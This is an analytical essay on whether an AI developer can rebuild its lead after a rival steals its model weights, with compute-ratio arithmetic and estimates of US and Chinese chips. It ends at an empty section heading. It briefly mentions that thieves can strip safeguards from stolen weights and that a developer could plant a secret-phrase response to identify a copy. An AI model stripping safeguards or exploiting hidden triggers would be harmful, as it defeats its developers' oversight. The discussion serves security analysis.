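# Can a robbed AI leader rebuild its lead through compute and talent?

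## What a theft transfers, and what it would mean to regain a lead

Weight theft is the unauthorized copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Governments and AI companies worry most that a rival (the thief) will steal the most capable model in existence from the developer or state that has it (the leader). The leader keeps its own copy and can still do everything it could before, but its lead over the thief is gone, or nearly gone. The dispute is over whether the leader will regain it.

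The rebuilding claim is that the leader uses its larger stock of chips, researchers and data to regain its earlier lead within one training cycle of the theft. A training cycle is the time between one major new model and the same developer's next. The closure claim is that the theft, together with the thief's own computing power (compute), ends the lead permanently.

Both claims depend on what the stolen file contains, how one measures a lead, and how long "permanently" is.

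### How a model is made and run

Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of small processing units that are loosely modelled on brain cells and pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, explains a weight as the strength of one connection between two units. During training, an algorithm rather than a person sets the weights, adjusting them slightly when the model makes a mistake and repeating this an enormous number of times. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

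The work begins well before the big training run. Researchers train many smaller models to find out which network design, data mixture and settings give the most capability for a given amount of compute. Most of these experiments fail, and what the staff learn from the failures is part of the developer's algorithmic insights. These insights are knowledge of how to train and run models well, held in people, code and documents. Other teams collect, filter and clean the training data.

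Pretraining comes next. The model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and picks up a broad base of knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which developers then refine for the work they want from it. In this stage, called post-training, they may train the model further on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A program can often check answers in mathematics and computer code, so reinforcement learning on them can run on a very large scale without human graders. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They also report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at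 the time of use. A thief gets the gains from post-training, because they are in the weights, but has to supply the extra compute.

Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, but every question and task requires more. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute to run than older models did. A developer also surrounds the model with other software, such as filters and scaffolding, which is code that lets the model use tools, keep notes and carry out long tasks. A thief has to rebuild or steal this software and fit the model to its own chips. The adaptation time is how long the thief takes to get the stolen model running well and in use.

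### What is in the file

The most valuable thing a thief gets is the finished model. The thief need not repeat the pretraining or reinforcement learning, and can immediately use the model for whatever the leader does. The thief can also strip out the safeguards, which Bengio and colleagues describe as much easier with access to the weights, train the model further, or distil it by training another model on its outputs. Distillation is also possible without theft, through ordinary paid access, but a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, and it has no such control over a stolen copy in someone else's data centre.

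The thief also learns the model's architecture, its internal layout. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on the motives of possible attackers, Banerjee judges that the weights reveal the architecture "but not much else". It is less certain how easily they reveal the architecture. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor points out that a weight file contains at least a list of arrays with their sizes, usually with helpful names. The contributor adds that a thief could find a missing detail such as the activation function (the simple formula each unit applies to its input) by trying the standard ones and testing the results. Another recalls that it took a fair amount of work to get Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, running properly, although the engineers had a paper describing it and a working,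 if faulty, implementation. This contributor guessed that a thief with only the list of named arrays would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contained.

Outsiders cannot tell where in that range an unreleased model would fall. This probably matters little in practice, because the same contributors and Banerjee expect that someone who can reach the weights could also reach much of the code. The sensible base case is therefore a thief who has the weights and enough code to run them, but not the research records and experience that produced the weights.

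The thief gains no chips or staff, and the people who ran the failed experiments still work for the leader. It also doesn't get the training data, except for fragments it can extract from the model, or most of the algorithmic insights, since a finished network results from thousands of decisions and carries few traces of the alternatives its makers rejected. Users of openly released models are in a similar position. Bengio and colleagues note that the developers of most such models publish the weights but not the training code or datasets. Outsiders can run and adapt these models, but they understand and adapt them better when the developer also shares the code and data.

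Banerjee allows one exception, for models that were trained on the developer's internal documents or that keep learning while in use. The weights of such a model may contain some trade secrets, which the thief could get by asking the model. A commenter on the post doubts this because current models do not reveal how they were trained, and their training data probably never included that material. Both may be right about different models. A developer has little reason to train a public model on its research notes, but it might well have used them to train a model for its own research.

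That leaves the next model, which the leader is still training or has finished but not released. Which model the thief took matters a great deal here. If it copied the model on public sale while the company was running a better one internally, the leader was still ahead immediately after the theft. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article on American security policy that predates the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, identifies the theft of internal models as the real danger for this reason, and Banerjee agrees that a thief gains most from stealing them. The leader's position depends on its best model, whether or not customers can buy it, so the theft of that model is the strongest test of the two claims.

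Sources disagree about how much such a file is worth without the rest. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, holds that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost, "eliminating the original provider's competitive advantage entirely". Banerjee thinks the leader would keep its advantage in the market, because a thief short of chips could not match its prices and the leader could release something better. *CloakLM* seems to count the cost of obtaining the model but not the cost of running it, which is very large for a popular service. Its conclusion fits a small company whose whole business is one model and whose competitor has chips to spare, but it applies poorly to a leader with more chips than anyone else.

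Banerjee also argues that if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best closed ones, stolen weights give the thief little that it couldn't get for free. The victim would lose little too, because its lead was already small.

### The public record of thefts

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of any AI model's weights, and no case appears to have been publicly confirmed in the year since. Several incidents in 2026 were similar enough to weight theft for headlines to confuse the two.

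In April, *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* (Davies, 2026) described how unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic, a leading American developer, was withholding from the public. Such access lets intruders use a model on the developer's own chips until the developer notices, but it does not give them the weights.

In May a group of hackers calling itself TeamPCP took some 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral and offered them for sale at about $25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* lists about five gigabytes of internal code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. An AI-written summary in the OECD's public incident database, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major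 Data Breach* (2026), says training data was also taken. If these accounts are right, the hackers did not get the finished model, but they got roughly what someone who stole only the weights would lack.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that six China-based firms had used distillation to extract capabilities from the main American model families, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the firms collected the models' outputs on an industrial scale. Training a student model on those outputs can bring a follower closer to the leader, but Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation alone cannot surpass the state of the art.

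In the most recent case, staff at OpenAI found a recording device on September 30, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television of an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged one of the company's engineers with putting it there. Meetings in that room often dealt with proprietary research, product plans and technical progress, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). In a statement quoted in Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, this was an attempt to steal know-how. The Cipher Brief recalls two older incidents that also targeted know-how: a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging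 system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets.

The public record could look the same whether no frontier model has been stolen or one has been stolen in secret. Bengio and colleagues cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A state that succeeded would have good reasons to keep quiet. Banerjee mentions the diplomatic harm from exposure and adds that a developer could recognise its own model in a rival's public service, for instance if it had trained the model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase. A careful thief would therefore run the model in private.

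No AI leader is known to have had its weights stolen and then either regained its lead or failed to. Arguments about whether one could recover therefore have to rely on arithmetic, the mechanics of training and comparisons with other technologies.

### Three measures of a lead

People usually state a lead in months. The Cipher Brief, for example, put China's lag behind the United States at seven to ten months at the time it was written. Such figures normally measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which depends on the follower's own speed. A follower that is six months behind by this measure will need twelve months to reach that level if it moves at half the leader's pace.

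A second measure is the difference in capability, as measured by test scores. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. On a chart of these scores over time, the vertical distance between the best closed and the best open models is the gap in capability, and the horizontal distance is the gap in time. The gap in time was about a year in the 2025 data.

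The third measure is the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the thief's. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a developer who finds a way to get the same result from half the chips doubles its effective compute. The compute ratio, which is the leader's usable compute divided by the thief's, leaves out methods.

A lead can shrink in months while growing in capability. Suppose that capability rises by 24 points on some index for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The leader then gains two points a month, so a six-month lead is worth 12 points. If progress becomes four times as fast and the lead shrinks to two months, the lead is worth 16 points.

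| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (points a month) | 2 | 8 |
| Lead in months | 6 | 2 |
| Lead in points | 12 | 16 |
| Lead as a ratio of effective compute | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The leader has lost two thirds of its lead in calendar time, but by the other measures it is further ahead than before. A lead that shrinks to a third of its length, measured in months, still spans more capability if progress has more than tripled in speed. The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive dates a drastic acceleration of AI progress to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing part in building its successors (Amodei, 2026). Anyone who compares a lead from before that summer with one from after it only in months may therefore conclude that the lead shrank when it grew.

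A theft affects these measures differently. Once the adaptation time has passed, both sides have the same best model, so the lead in months and the difference in capability are close to zero, and the effective compute behind each side's best model is equal. The compute ratio is unchanged because each side still owns the chips it had before. The rebuilding claim is that this compute ratio, together with the people and methods around it, will return the other measures to their earlier values. How fast it could do so can be calculated.

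### What counts as regaining, and for how long

If a leader was six months ahead before the theft and its next model, one training cycle later, puts it three months ahead of the thief's best, both claims are false. The closure claim is false because there is a lead again, and the rebuilding claim is false because the leader has regained only half of its earlier lead. Both are also false if the leader needs three cycles to get back to six months. Many outcomes fall between the two claims, and much of what writers on either side say would be true of one of them. "The leader will pull ahead again" is a far weaker statement than "the leader will be as far ahead as it was", and evidence for it is easier to find. A claim that the lead has been regained also has to specify the measure. In the table's example, a leader who gets back to a two-month lead after a theft has less than its earlier lead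 in calendar time but more than its earlier lead in capability.

"Permanently" is harder, because it can mean at least three things.

Nobody has an argument that a theft would close a lead forever, and it matters little who is ahead in forty years. Still, some statements of the closure view come close to that claim in tone. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that an adversary need only steal one file to match trillions of dollars and decades of work, and asks the reader to imagine Nazi Germany with an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. But a country that matches its rival on one day may not stay level afterwards. The duplicates would have given Germany the bombs without the laboratory or the plants that made the material for more. The same chapter treats weights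 and algorithmic secrets as separate assets, each needing its own protection, which would be odd if stealing the weights also gave the thief the secrets.

But in 1945 the bombs might have been enough, which suggests another meaning, that the lead need only stay closed until the contest is decided. That happens when one side gains a military or technological advantage that the other can no longer undo. If that moment is two years away, two years of parity would matter as much as permanent parity. An AI system that speeds up AI research could bring the moment closer. This speedup is usually measured by the AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster a developer's research on methods goes with its AI systems than without them. Banerjee imagines a stolen internal model with a multiplier of five, which would make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to leapfrog the others. The Cipher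 Brief likewise expects stolen models to speed up Chinese research and so bring "long-term technological parity", though it gives no date and long-term does not necessarily mean permanent.

"Permanently" can also mean until the balance of chips changes. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has publicly argued for tighter export controls, so this is the view of an interested party. If it is right, parity or a lead lasts only while the distribution of chips stays roughly the same. A closure claim in this sense means that the thief, with its current share of the world's compute, can stay level from a common starting point. This claim is more modest than the others, and figures on chips can be used to test it, though not to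 show when a contest is decided.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" by stealing weights. Warnings like this are often quoted, but they fit none of the meanings above because they describe only the leader's immediate loss. They could be true whether the leader recovered fully a year later or never recovered.

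All this assumes the basic case, in which a rival steals the leader's best model once and then has to build its own successor to it. Banerjee thinks an attacker may have only one chance, because developers would tighten their security in response, but also says that many chances would not be surprising, because security is hard. A thief who can steal every new model has less need to keep up in training, so the compute ratio matters much less.

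## How a compute advantage becomes a lead in months

A thief who steals a model once gets only the training the leader has already done. If each generation of models takes far more effective compute than the one before, that training soon becomes a small part of the total behind either side's best model. The gap between the two sides then comes from the training each has done since the theft, and the leader has done more because it has more chips. On this argument, the lead returns to the size the compute ratio would have given it without the theft.

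The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this reasoning to defend its scenario of a race between the United States and China. In the scenario, China steals both finished weights and algorithmic secrets but stays three to six months behind through 2028, because "it all comes down to compute". A lead like that would refute the closure claim but would less clearly support the rebuilding claim. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese developer about six months behind in mid-2026, before the theft, so a three-month lead afterwards would be only about half the original one.

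### The lag without a theft

Suppose for now that nobody steals anything. The leader and a rival both multiply their effective compute by a factor G every year. Their methods are equally good, and the leader always has R times as much compute as the rival. The rival reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R. That takes L years, where G^L = R, and so

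lag in years = ln(R) / ln(G)

Because both sides grow at the same rate, L is also the time since the leader passed the rival's present level. If one side grew more slowly, these two measures of the lead could differ widely. The table gives the lag in months for some invented but plausible values.

| Compute ratio | G = 4 | G = 10 | G = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| R = 5 | 13.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
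| R = 10 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 8.1 |

Extra chips add few months to a leader's lead. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each doubling of the leader's compute advantage adds 3.6 months. A leader with five times its rival's compute would have to buy as many chips as it already owns to extend its lead from 8.4 months to 12. Very long leads are therefore expensive. Anthropic has suggested that stricter limits on chips and distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. A 24-month lead requires a hundredfold advantage in effective compute at tenfold yearly growth, or a sixteenfold advantage at fourfold growth.

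The ratio in the formula should be between single projects, not countries. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five. But many companies share the American chips, and the group imagined a Chinese national project with 10% of the world's compute facing an American company with 15 to 20%, a ratio between 1.5 and 2. For that ratio, the formula gives a lead of 3.5 to 6 months if G = 4, which is close to the group's own range, and 2.1 to 3.6 months if G = 10. Current estimates of the ratio and G vary widely between sources, so the match only suggests that the forecast is reasonable.

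### Recovery after a theft

Suppose a theft interrupts this steady state when R = 5, and one unit is the amount of training that went into the stolen model. Just before the theft, the leader's best model has 1 unit of training and the thief's has 0.2. Just after it, both sides have a model with 1 unit. Assume the leader's cumulative training grows fivefold with each training cycle, while the thief continues training the stolen model with a fifth of the leader's compute. During the first cycle, the leader adds 4 units and reaches 5, while the thief adds 0.8 and reaches 1.8.

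| Cycles since the theft | Leader's total | Thief's total | Ratio | Share of the old lead regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 63% |
| 2 | 25 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 91% |
| 3 | 125 | 25.8 | 4.8 | 98% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold increase in effective compute counts the same. The share after one cycle, for example, is ln(5/1.8) / ln(5). If the leader's effective compute grows smoothly, the same shares apply to the lead in months. With G = 10, the leader is 5.3 months ahead after one cycle, compared with 8.4 before the theft.

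The thief's column shows why the stolen training matters less over time. Without the theft, the thief's total would have gone from 0.2 to 1, then 5, then 25. With it, the totals are 1.8, 5.8 and 25.8. The theft adds 0.8 units to each total, which is 44% of everything the thief has after one cycle and 3% after three. Better training methods don't stop this, because they raise the value of the compute a developer uses from then on but don't improve existing weights.

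The leader recovers much more slowly when growth is slower. If its total grows by only half in each cycle, it reaches 1.5 after the first, against 1.1 for the thief, and has regained 19% of its old lead. It has regained 37% after two cycles and 51% after three, and does not pass 90% until the eighth. Both sides have the same chips as before, in the same ratio. Recovery "within one cycle" therefore depends at least as much on how far each generation outgrows the last as on who has more compute.

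A general formula makes this easier to see. When the leader's total has grown x-fold since the theft, the thief's total is 1 + (x − 1)/R, and the share of the old lead that the leader has regained is

1 − ln(1 + (R − 1)/x) / ln(R)

The share approaches 100% without reaching it, so a threshold is needed for saying that a lead has returned. If the threshold is 90%, a leader with R = 5 needs its total to grow about 23-fold. *AI 2027* gives larger increases between single generations, with training compute of 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁷ for its fictional Agent-1. These increases are roughly 67-fold and 200-fold, and under the formula they would restore 96% and 99% of the lead in one cycle. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released GPT-4 in 2023, and if a leader takes one three-year cycle to recover, its rival will be close behind for much of that time.

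Recovery time varies less when measured in months than in training cycles. At tenfold yearly growth, 23-fold growth takes 16 months, whether the leader trains two new models in that period or eight. The compute ratio changes this figure little, from 14 months for R = 2 to a little over 18 for R = 10, because a leader with a larger ratio pulls away faster but also had a longer lead to regain. For R = 5, recovery takes about twice as long as the original lead at any growth rate, because slower growth lengthens both in the same proportion. On these assumptions, a leader that was eight months ahead would need a training cycle of about 16 months for the rebuilding claim to hold. If its cycle is six months, the claim fails, even though the leader regains the same lead on the same date.

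The example slightly understates the leader's recovery because it assumes the thief begins further training on the day of the theft. If adaptation instead took up the first quarter of the first cycle, and the thief's chips did no useful training during that time, the leader would regain 67% in that cycle rather than 63%. The difference is small because, in a programme that grows this fast, most of the training comes late in the cycle.

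In *AI 2027*, the leader recovers far faster than any of this arithmetic allows. China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, and by March the leader has Agent-3. A stock of chips can't grow enough in a month to explain that. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 find better ways of training, so the speed comes from AI doing AI research and not from the compute ratio alone. The leader is also updating Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately.

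### When methods are unequal

So far R has stood for the ratio of both chips and effective compute. If the leader gets m times as much out of each chip as its rival does, the ratio of effective compute becomes m × R. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* measures such advantages as compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means a method reaches the same result with half the compute. It quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds such gains, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and once in a while of about 10. A leader with R = 5 that kept a single twofold gain to itself would have an effective ratio of 10 and, with G = 10, a lead of 12 months.

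The AI Futures Project doubts that such gaps last. It believes the large developers stay within about a year of each other because they hire one another's researchers, read one another's papers and learn from talking to one another's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up by using it more cleverly. An innovation that both sides adopt leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, so the developer with less compute needs one that benefits it more than the leader. The essay finds little reason to expect that developer to invent faster, since testing new methods takes a lot of compute and richer companies can pay more for researchers. Each side can also copy the other. Even a developer that understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the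 leader would keep improving during that time.

In its essay, Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation may reduce the compute a follower needs by several times, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. For example, a threefold saving would cut the effective ratio from 10 to 3.3 and the lag from 12 months to about 6. The same saving would be available before and after a theft, so it would shrink the lead in both cases. It would slow the leader's recovery only if the thief could distil more, or more cheaply, than before the theft.

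The leader may still get better results from the same methods as its rivals, because many methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a network design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. In the paper's made-up numbers, the design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. If the gain rises evenly between those sizes, a developer with five times the compute gets about 1.2 times the benefit from the design. Its effective compute advantage would then be sixfold, and its lead would be about nine months instead of the 8.4 months that chips alone would give. This one method would add a few weeks to the lead, and relying on many such methods could add considerably more.

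### When a stolen model is hard to build on

The example also assumes that none of the thief's further training is wasted, so 0.8 units of compute add 0.8 units to the stolen model. This may overstate the thief's progress. If half of that compute is wasted because the finished network is hard to improve, the thief's total after one cycle is 1.4, and the leader regains 79% of its lead instead of 63%.

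In the extreme case, both sides have to start every generation from scratch. The leader uses its 4 new units to train a fresh model. The thief has only enough compute for a model of 0.8 units, which is worse than the one it stole, so it keeps using the stolen one. After one cycle, the leader is four times ahead and has regained 86% of its old lead. After the next, the leader's new model has 20 units and the thief's has 4, and the recovery is complete. The thief would have gained little more than one cycle's use of a first-rate model. How closely real models resemble either case depends on how well an already trained network responds to further training.

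### When the ratio moves

A lead can also fail to return because the compute ratio has changed. The AI Futures Project expected national shares of AI chips to stay about the same through 2027. The group thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls no better than before, or in the late 2030s if enforcement was strict. If R falls from 5 to 2, the lag at G = 10 falls from 8.4 months to 3.6, with or without a theft. An observer who knew only that a model was stolen and that the lead was smaller afterwards could easily mistake the theft for the cause.

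Stealing a model and acquiring more chips can work together. A thief that expects to have many more chips in two years can use a stolen model to keep up until then, even if the model's advantage would have faded soon after. By the time the stolen model's training no longer matters, the leader no longer has the compute advantage that would have restored its lead.

There is some evidence that the lag stays stable when the compute ratio does. Epoch AI's essay concludes that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had changed little up to April 2026, and that this is why the capability gap had also changed little. The conclusion is tentative because good data exist only for the compute used in individual training runs, where the gap had grown somewhat, and because the best models are not always those that used the most compute.

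Chip ownership is also only a rough guide to how much compute a developer uses for training. According to the same essay, developers use most of their compute for experiments and much of the rest to serve customers. A thief with a stolen model might cut back on both for a while and double the share it uses for training. The leader's advantage in training compute would then fall to a ratio of 2.5, and it would regain 41% of its lead in the first cycle. Cutting experiments would hold the thief back later, because developers use them to find new methods. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they could copy the leaders' published ideas.

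### When progress has a ceiling

All of these calculations count compute and assume that more compute always produces more capability. That assumption is an old one in this debate. Soon after GPT-4 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) examined what happens as training gets cheaper in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The cost of training an image classifier, for example, had fallen from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

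Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on training compute. They assume that better chips and methods let a given budget buy more performance every year, for the largest investor as well as everyone else, which they call the performance effect. A given performance also costs less each year, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. In their example, three developers have fixed budgets. The largest reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it a period later, and an individual later still, when the largest developer has moved well beyond it.

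This is a more general form of the rebuilding argument, written about the spread of technology rather than theft. The simple version of the model excludes theft, because each developer can use only what it has trained itself. Pilz and colleagues briefly mention espionage as a danger to the victim and to society, but don't work out how it would affect a lead. They also qualify their claim that the leader keeps its advantage, which holds "absent a ceiling on absolute performance". For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from having the best one. Near such a ceiling, cheaper training does little for the leader but still helps everyone behind it.

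Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned this condition into an objection to the whole idea that compute secures a lead. They start from a published scaling law for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in operations. The first term shrinks as compute grows. The second is a floor, the part of human text that no model can predict. They then compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year, while both benefit from the same improvements in chips and methods. The difference in loss starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, although the gap in spending keeps widening. With their values the peak comes a little over three years after $1,000 was enough to train a leading model. With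 an older estimate of the exponent it comes after about ten. In January 2026 the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) put the reason in plain terms: each extra dollar buys a smaller improvement.

A thief is much better placed than the $1,000 developer, because the thief's compute grows along with the leader's. The table applies the same exponent to the worked example, with R = 5 and fivefold growth per cycle. It shows the gap in loss between the two sides as a percentage of the gap just before the theft.

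| Cycles since the theft | With the theft | Without a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 47% | 78% |
| 2 | 54% | 61% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% |
| 4 | 37% | 37% |

Measured this way, the leader never regains more than about 55% of its old advantage, and from the third cycle on it loses what it regained. A thief that starts from the leader's model and keeps adding compute converges on the leader, but the right-hand column converges to the same point. By the third cycle the theft makes almost no difference, and the remaining effect comes from the floor. The lead in months and the ratio of effective compute recover exactly as they did before, because the floor affects neither. The leader is again about eight months ahead, but those eight months give it a smaller and smaller advantage.

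Even a small difference in loss can matter in practice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that tasks with several steps magnify small differences, since the model has to get every step right, and that the leader's advantage then lasts longer. A slight edge can also decide a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed is worth a lot of money. Compute keeps some of its value even at the ceiling, because if both sides have equally good models, the one with five times the chips can run about five times as many copies.

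The evidence for a nearby ceiling was mixed when Gundlach and colleagues wrote, and it has weakened since. They found that models with a low, fixed price per use were catching up with the best models. Their main calculation is closer to a comparison of models of a fixed size, and for those the data were inconclusive, suggesting if anything a constant or growing gap. They say their result holds for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure about models that learn by reinforcement or from self-generated data, two methods that leading developers now rely on heavily.

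OpenAI has since published its own measurements, which give the loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward on a fixed sample of the company's code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. If OpenAI were close to a floor, the loss would be falling more slowly than before. Even if pretraining loss reached a floor, capability could still improve, because the measure leaves out everything a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

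The steep part of the curve may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum post, suggests it occurred because OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem and got two years of ordinary research gains at once. If so, there is still no sign of a ceiling, but growth from one generation to the next is much less even than in the worked example, and the date of a theft would matter a great deal. A copy of OpenAI's best model stolen in January 2026 would have fallen behind within months. If the theft came just after such a jump, with slow growth ahead, the leader might regain 19% of its lead in the next cycle and 37% over two cycles.

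## How large the compute advantage is

In the worked example, the leader had five times the thief's compute. Nearly all published estimates compare the United States with China, so the two countries serve here as proxies for the leader and the thief. The estimated ratio ranges from less than 2 to about 14, depending on whether one compares whole countries, single developers or single data centres. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the formula gives a lead of two months for a ratio of 1.5 and nearly fourteen months for a ratio of 14.

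### Chips by country

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates that draws partly on customs records, puts 72% of all AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By that estimate, the United States has about seven times as much as China. The AI Futures Project's shares for 2024 gave it five times as much.

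Customs records show where chips end up, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore tried to count all the compute Chinese companies could use, up to about the end of 2025. It estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that chip designers had sold worldwide. A colleague independently reached nearly the same total by working backwards from the compute China's AI models need.

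| Source of Chinese compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

If the American share of those 20 million is 72%, the United States has about 14.4 million, five times what Chinese companies can use and eight times what is located in China. The uncertainty is large, because ChinaTalk's range for the Chinese total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, allows any ratio from three to eight.

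The higher ratio probably better reflects a thief's position, because running a stolen model in a foreign company's data centre risks discovery, and the American government could press the operator to cut the customer off. A thief might still rent chips for other work to free its own for the stolen model, but the most sensitive third of its planned work would have to fit on chips it controls.

### Chips by developer

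American chips are spread across many owners and uses. Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out or use it for tasks such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time, or 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more than any of them, but its AI division, DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's compute.

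The AI Futures Project estimated a lower ratio for single projects, with 15 to 20% of world compute in the leading American project and 10% in the Chinese one. It assumed that China would move two thirds of its chips into one national project, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027, while American compute remained scattered. The group called this assumption conservative, meaning that it favoured China, and expected a larger American advantage if China concentrated its chips more slowly.

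The American half of the forecast has held up well. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both kept growing at that pace through 2026, OpenAI would end the year with 13 to 20% of the world's compute.

The Chinese half has much less support. At the end of 2025, a project with 10% of the world's compute would have needed between 1.6 and 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as there was in all of China. According to the available figures, China's chips are divided among many companies. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's own cloud bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's, which would mean OpenAI outspent the two by more than twenty to one. However, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are richer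 than MiniMax and Zhipu and have large clusters of their own. OpenAI's advantage over the best-equipped of these three could be well below tenfold.

The US advantage also shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia where the Chinese chip designer Huawei runs an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of its own chips. This is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and 3% of ChinaTalk's estimate of total Chinese capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

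The forecast allowed until 2027, so it could still come true. For now, a ratio of ten describes the known Chinese developers better than a ratio of two. But a ratio of two is possible in principle, because the total compute available to Chinese companies at the end of 2025 was more than one and a half times OpenAI's. If the Chinese government forced companies to pool their chips, it could remove most of the American leader's advantage without obtaining more chips.

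### Which way the ratio is moving

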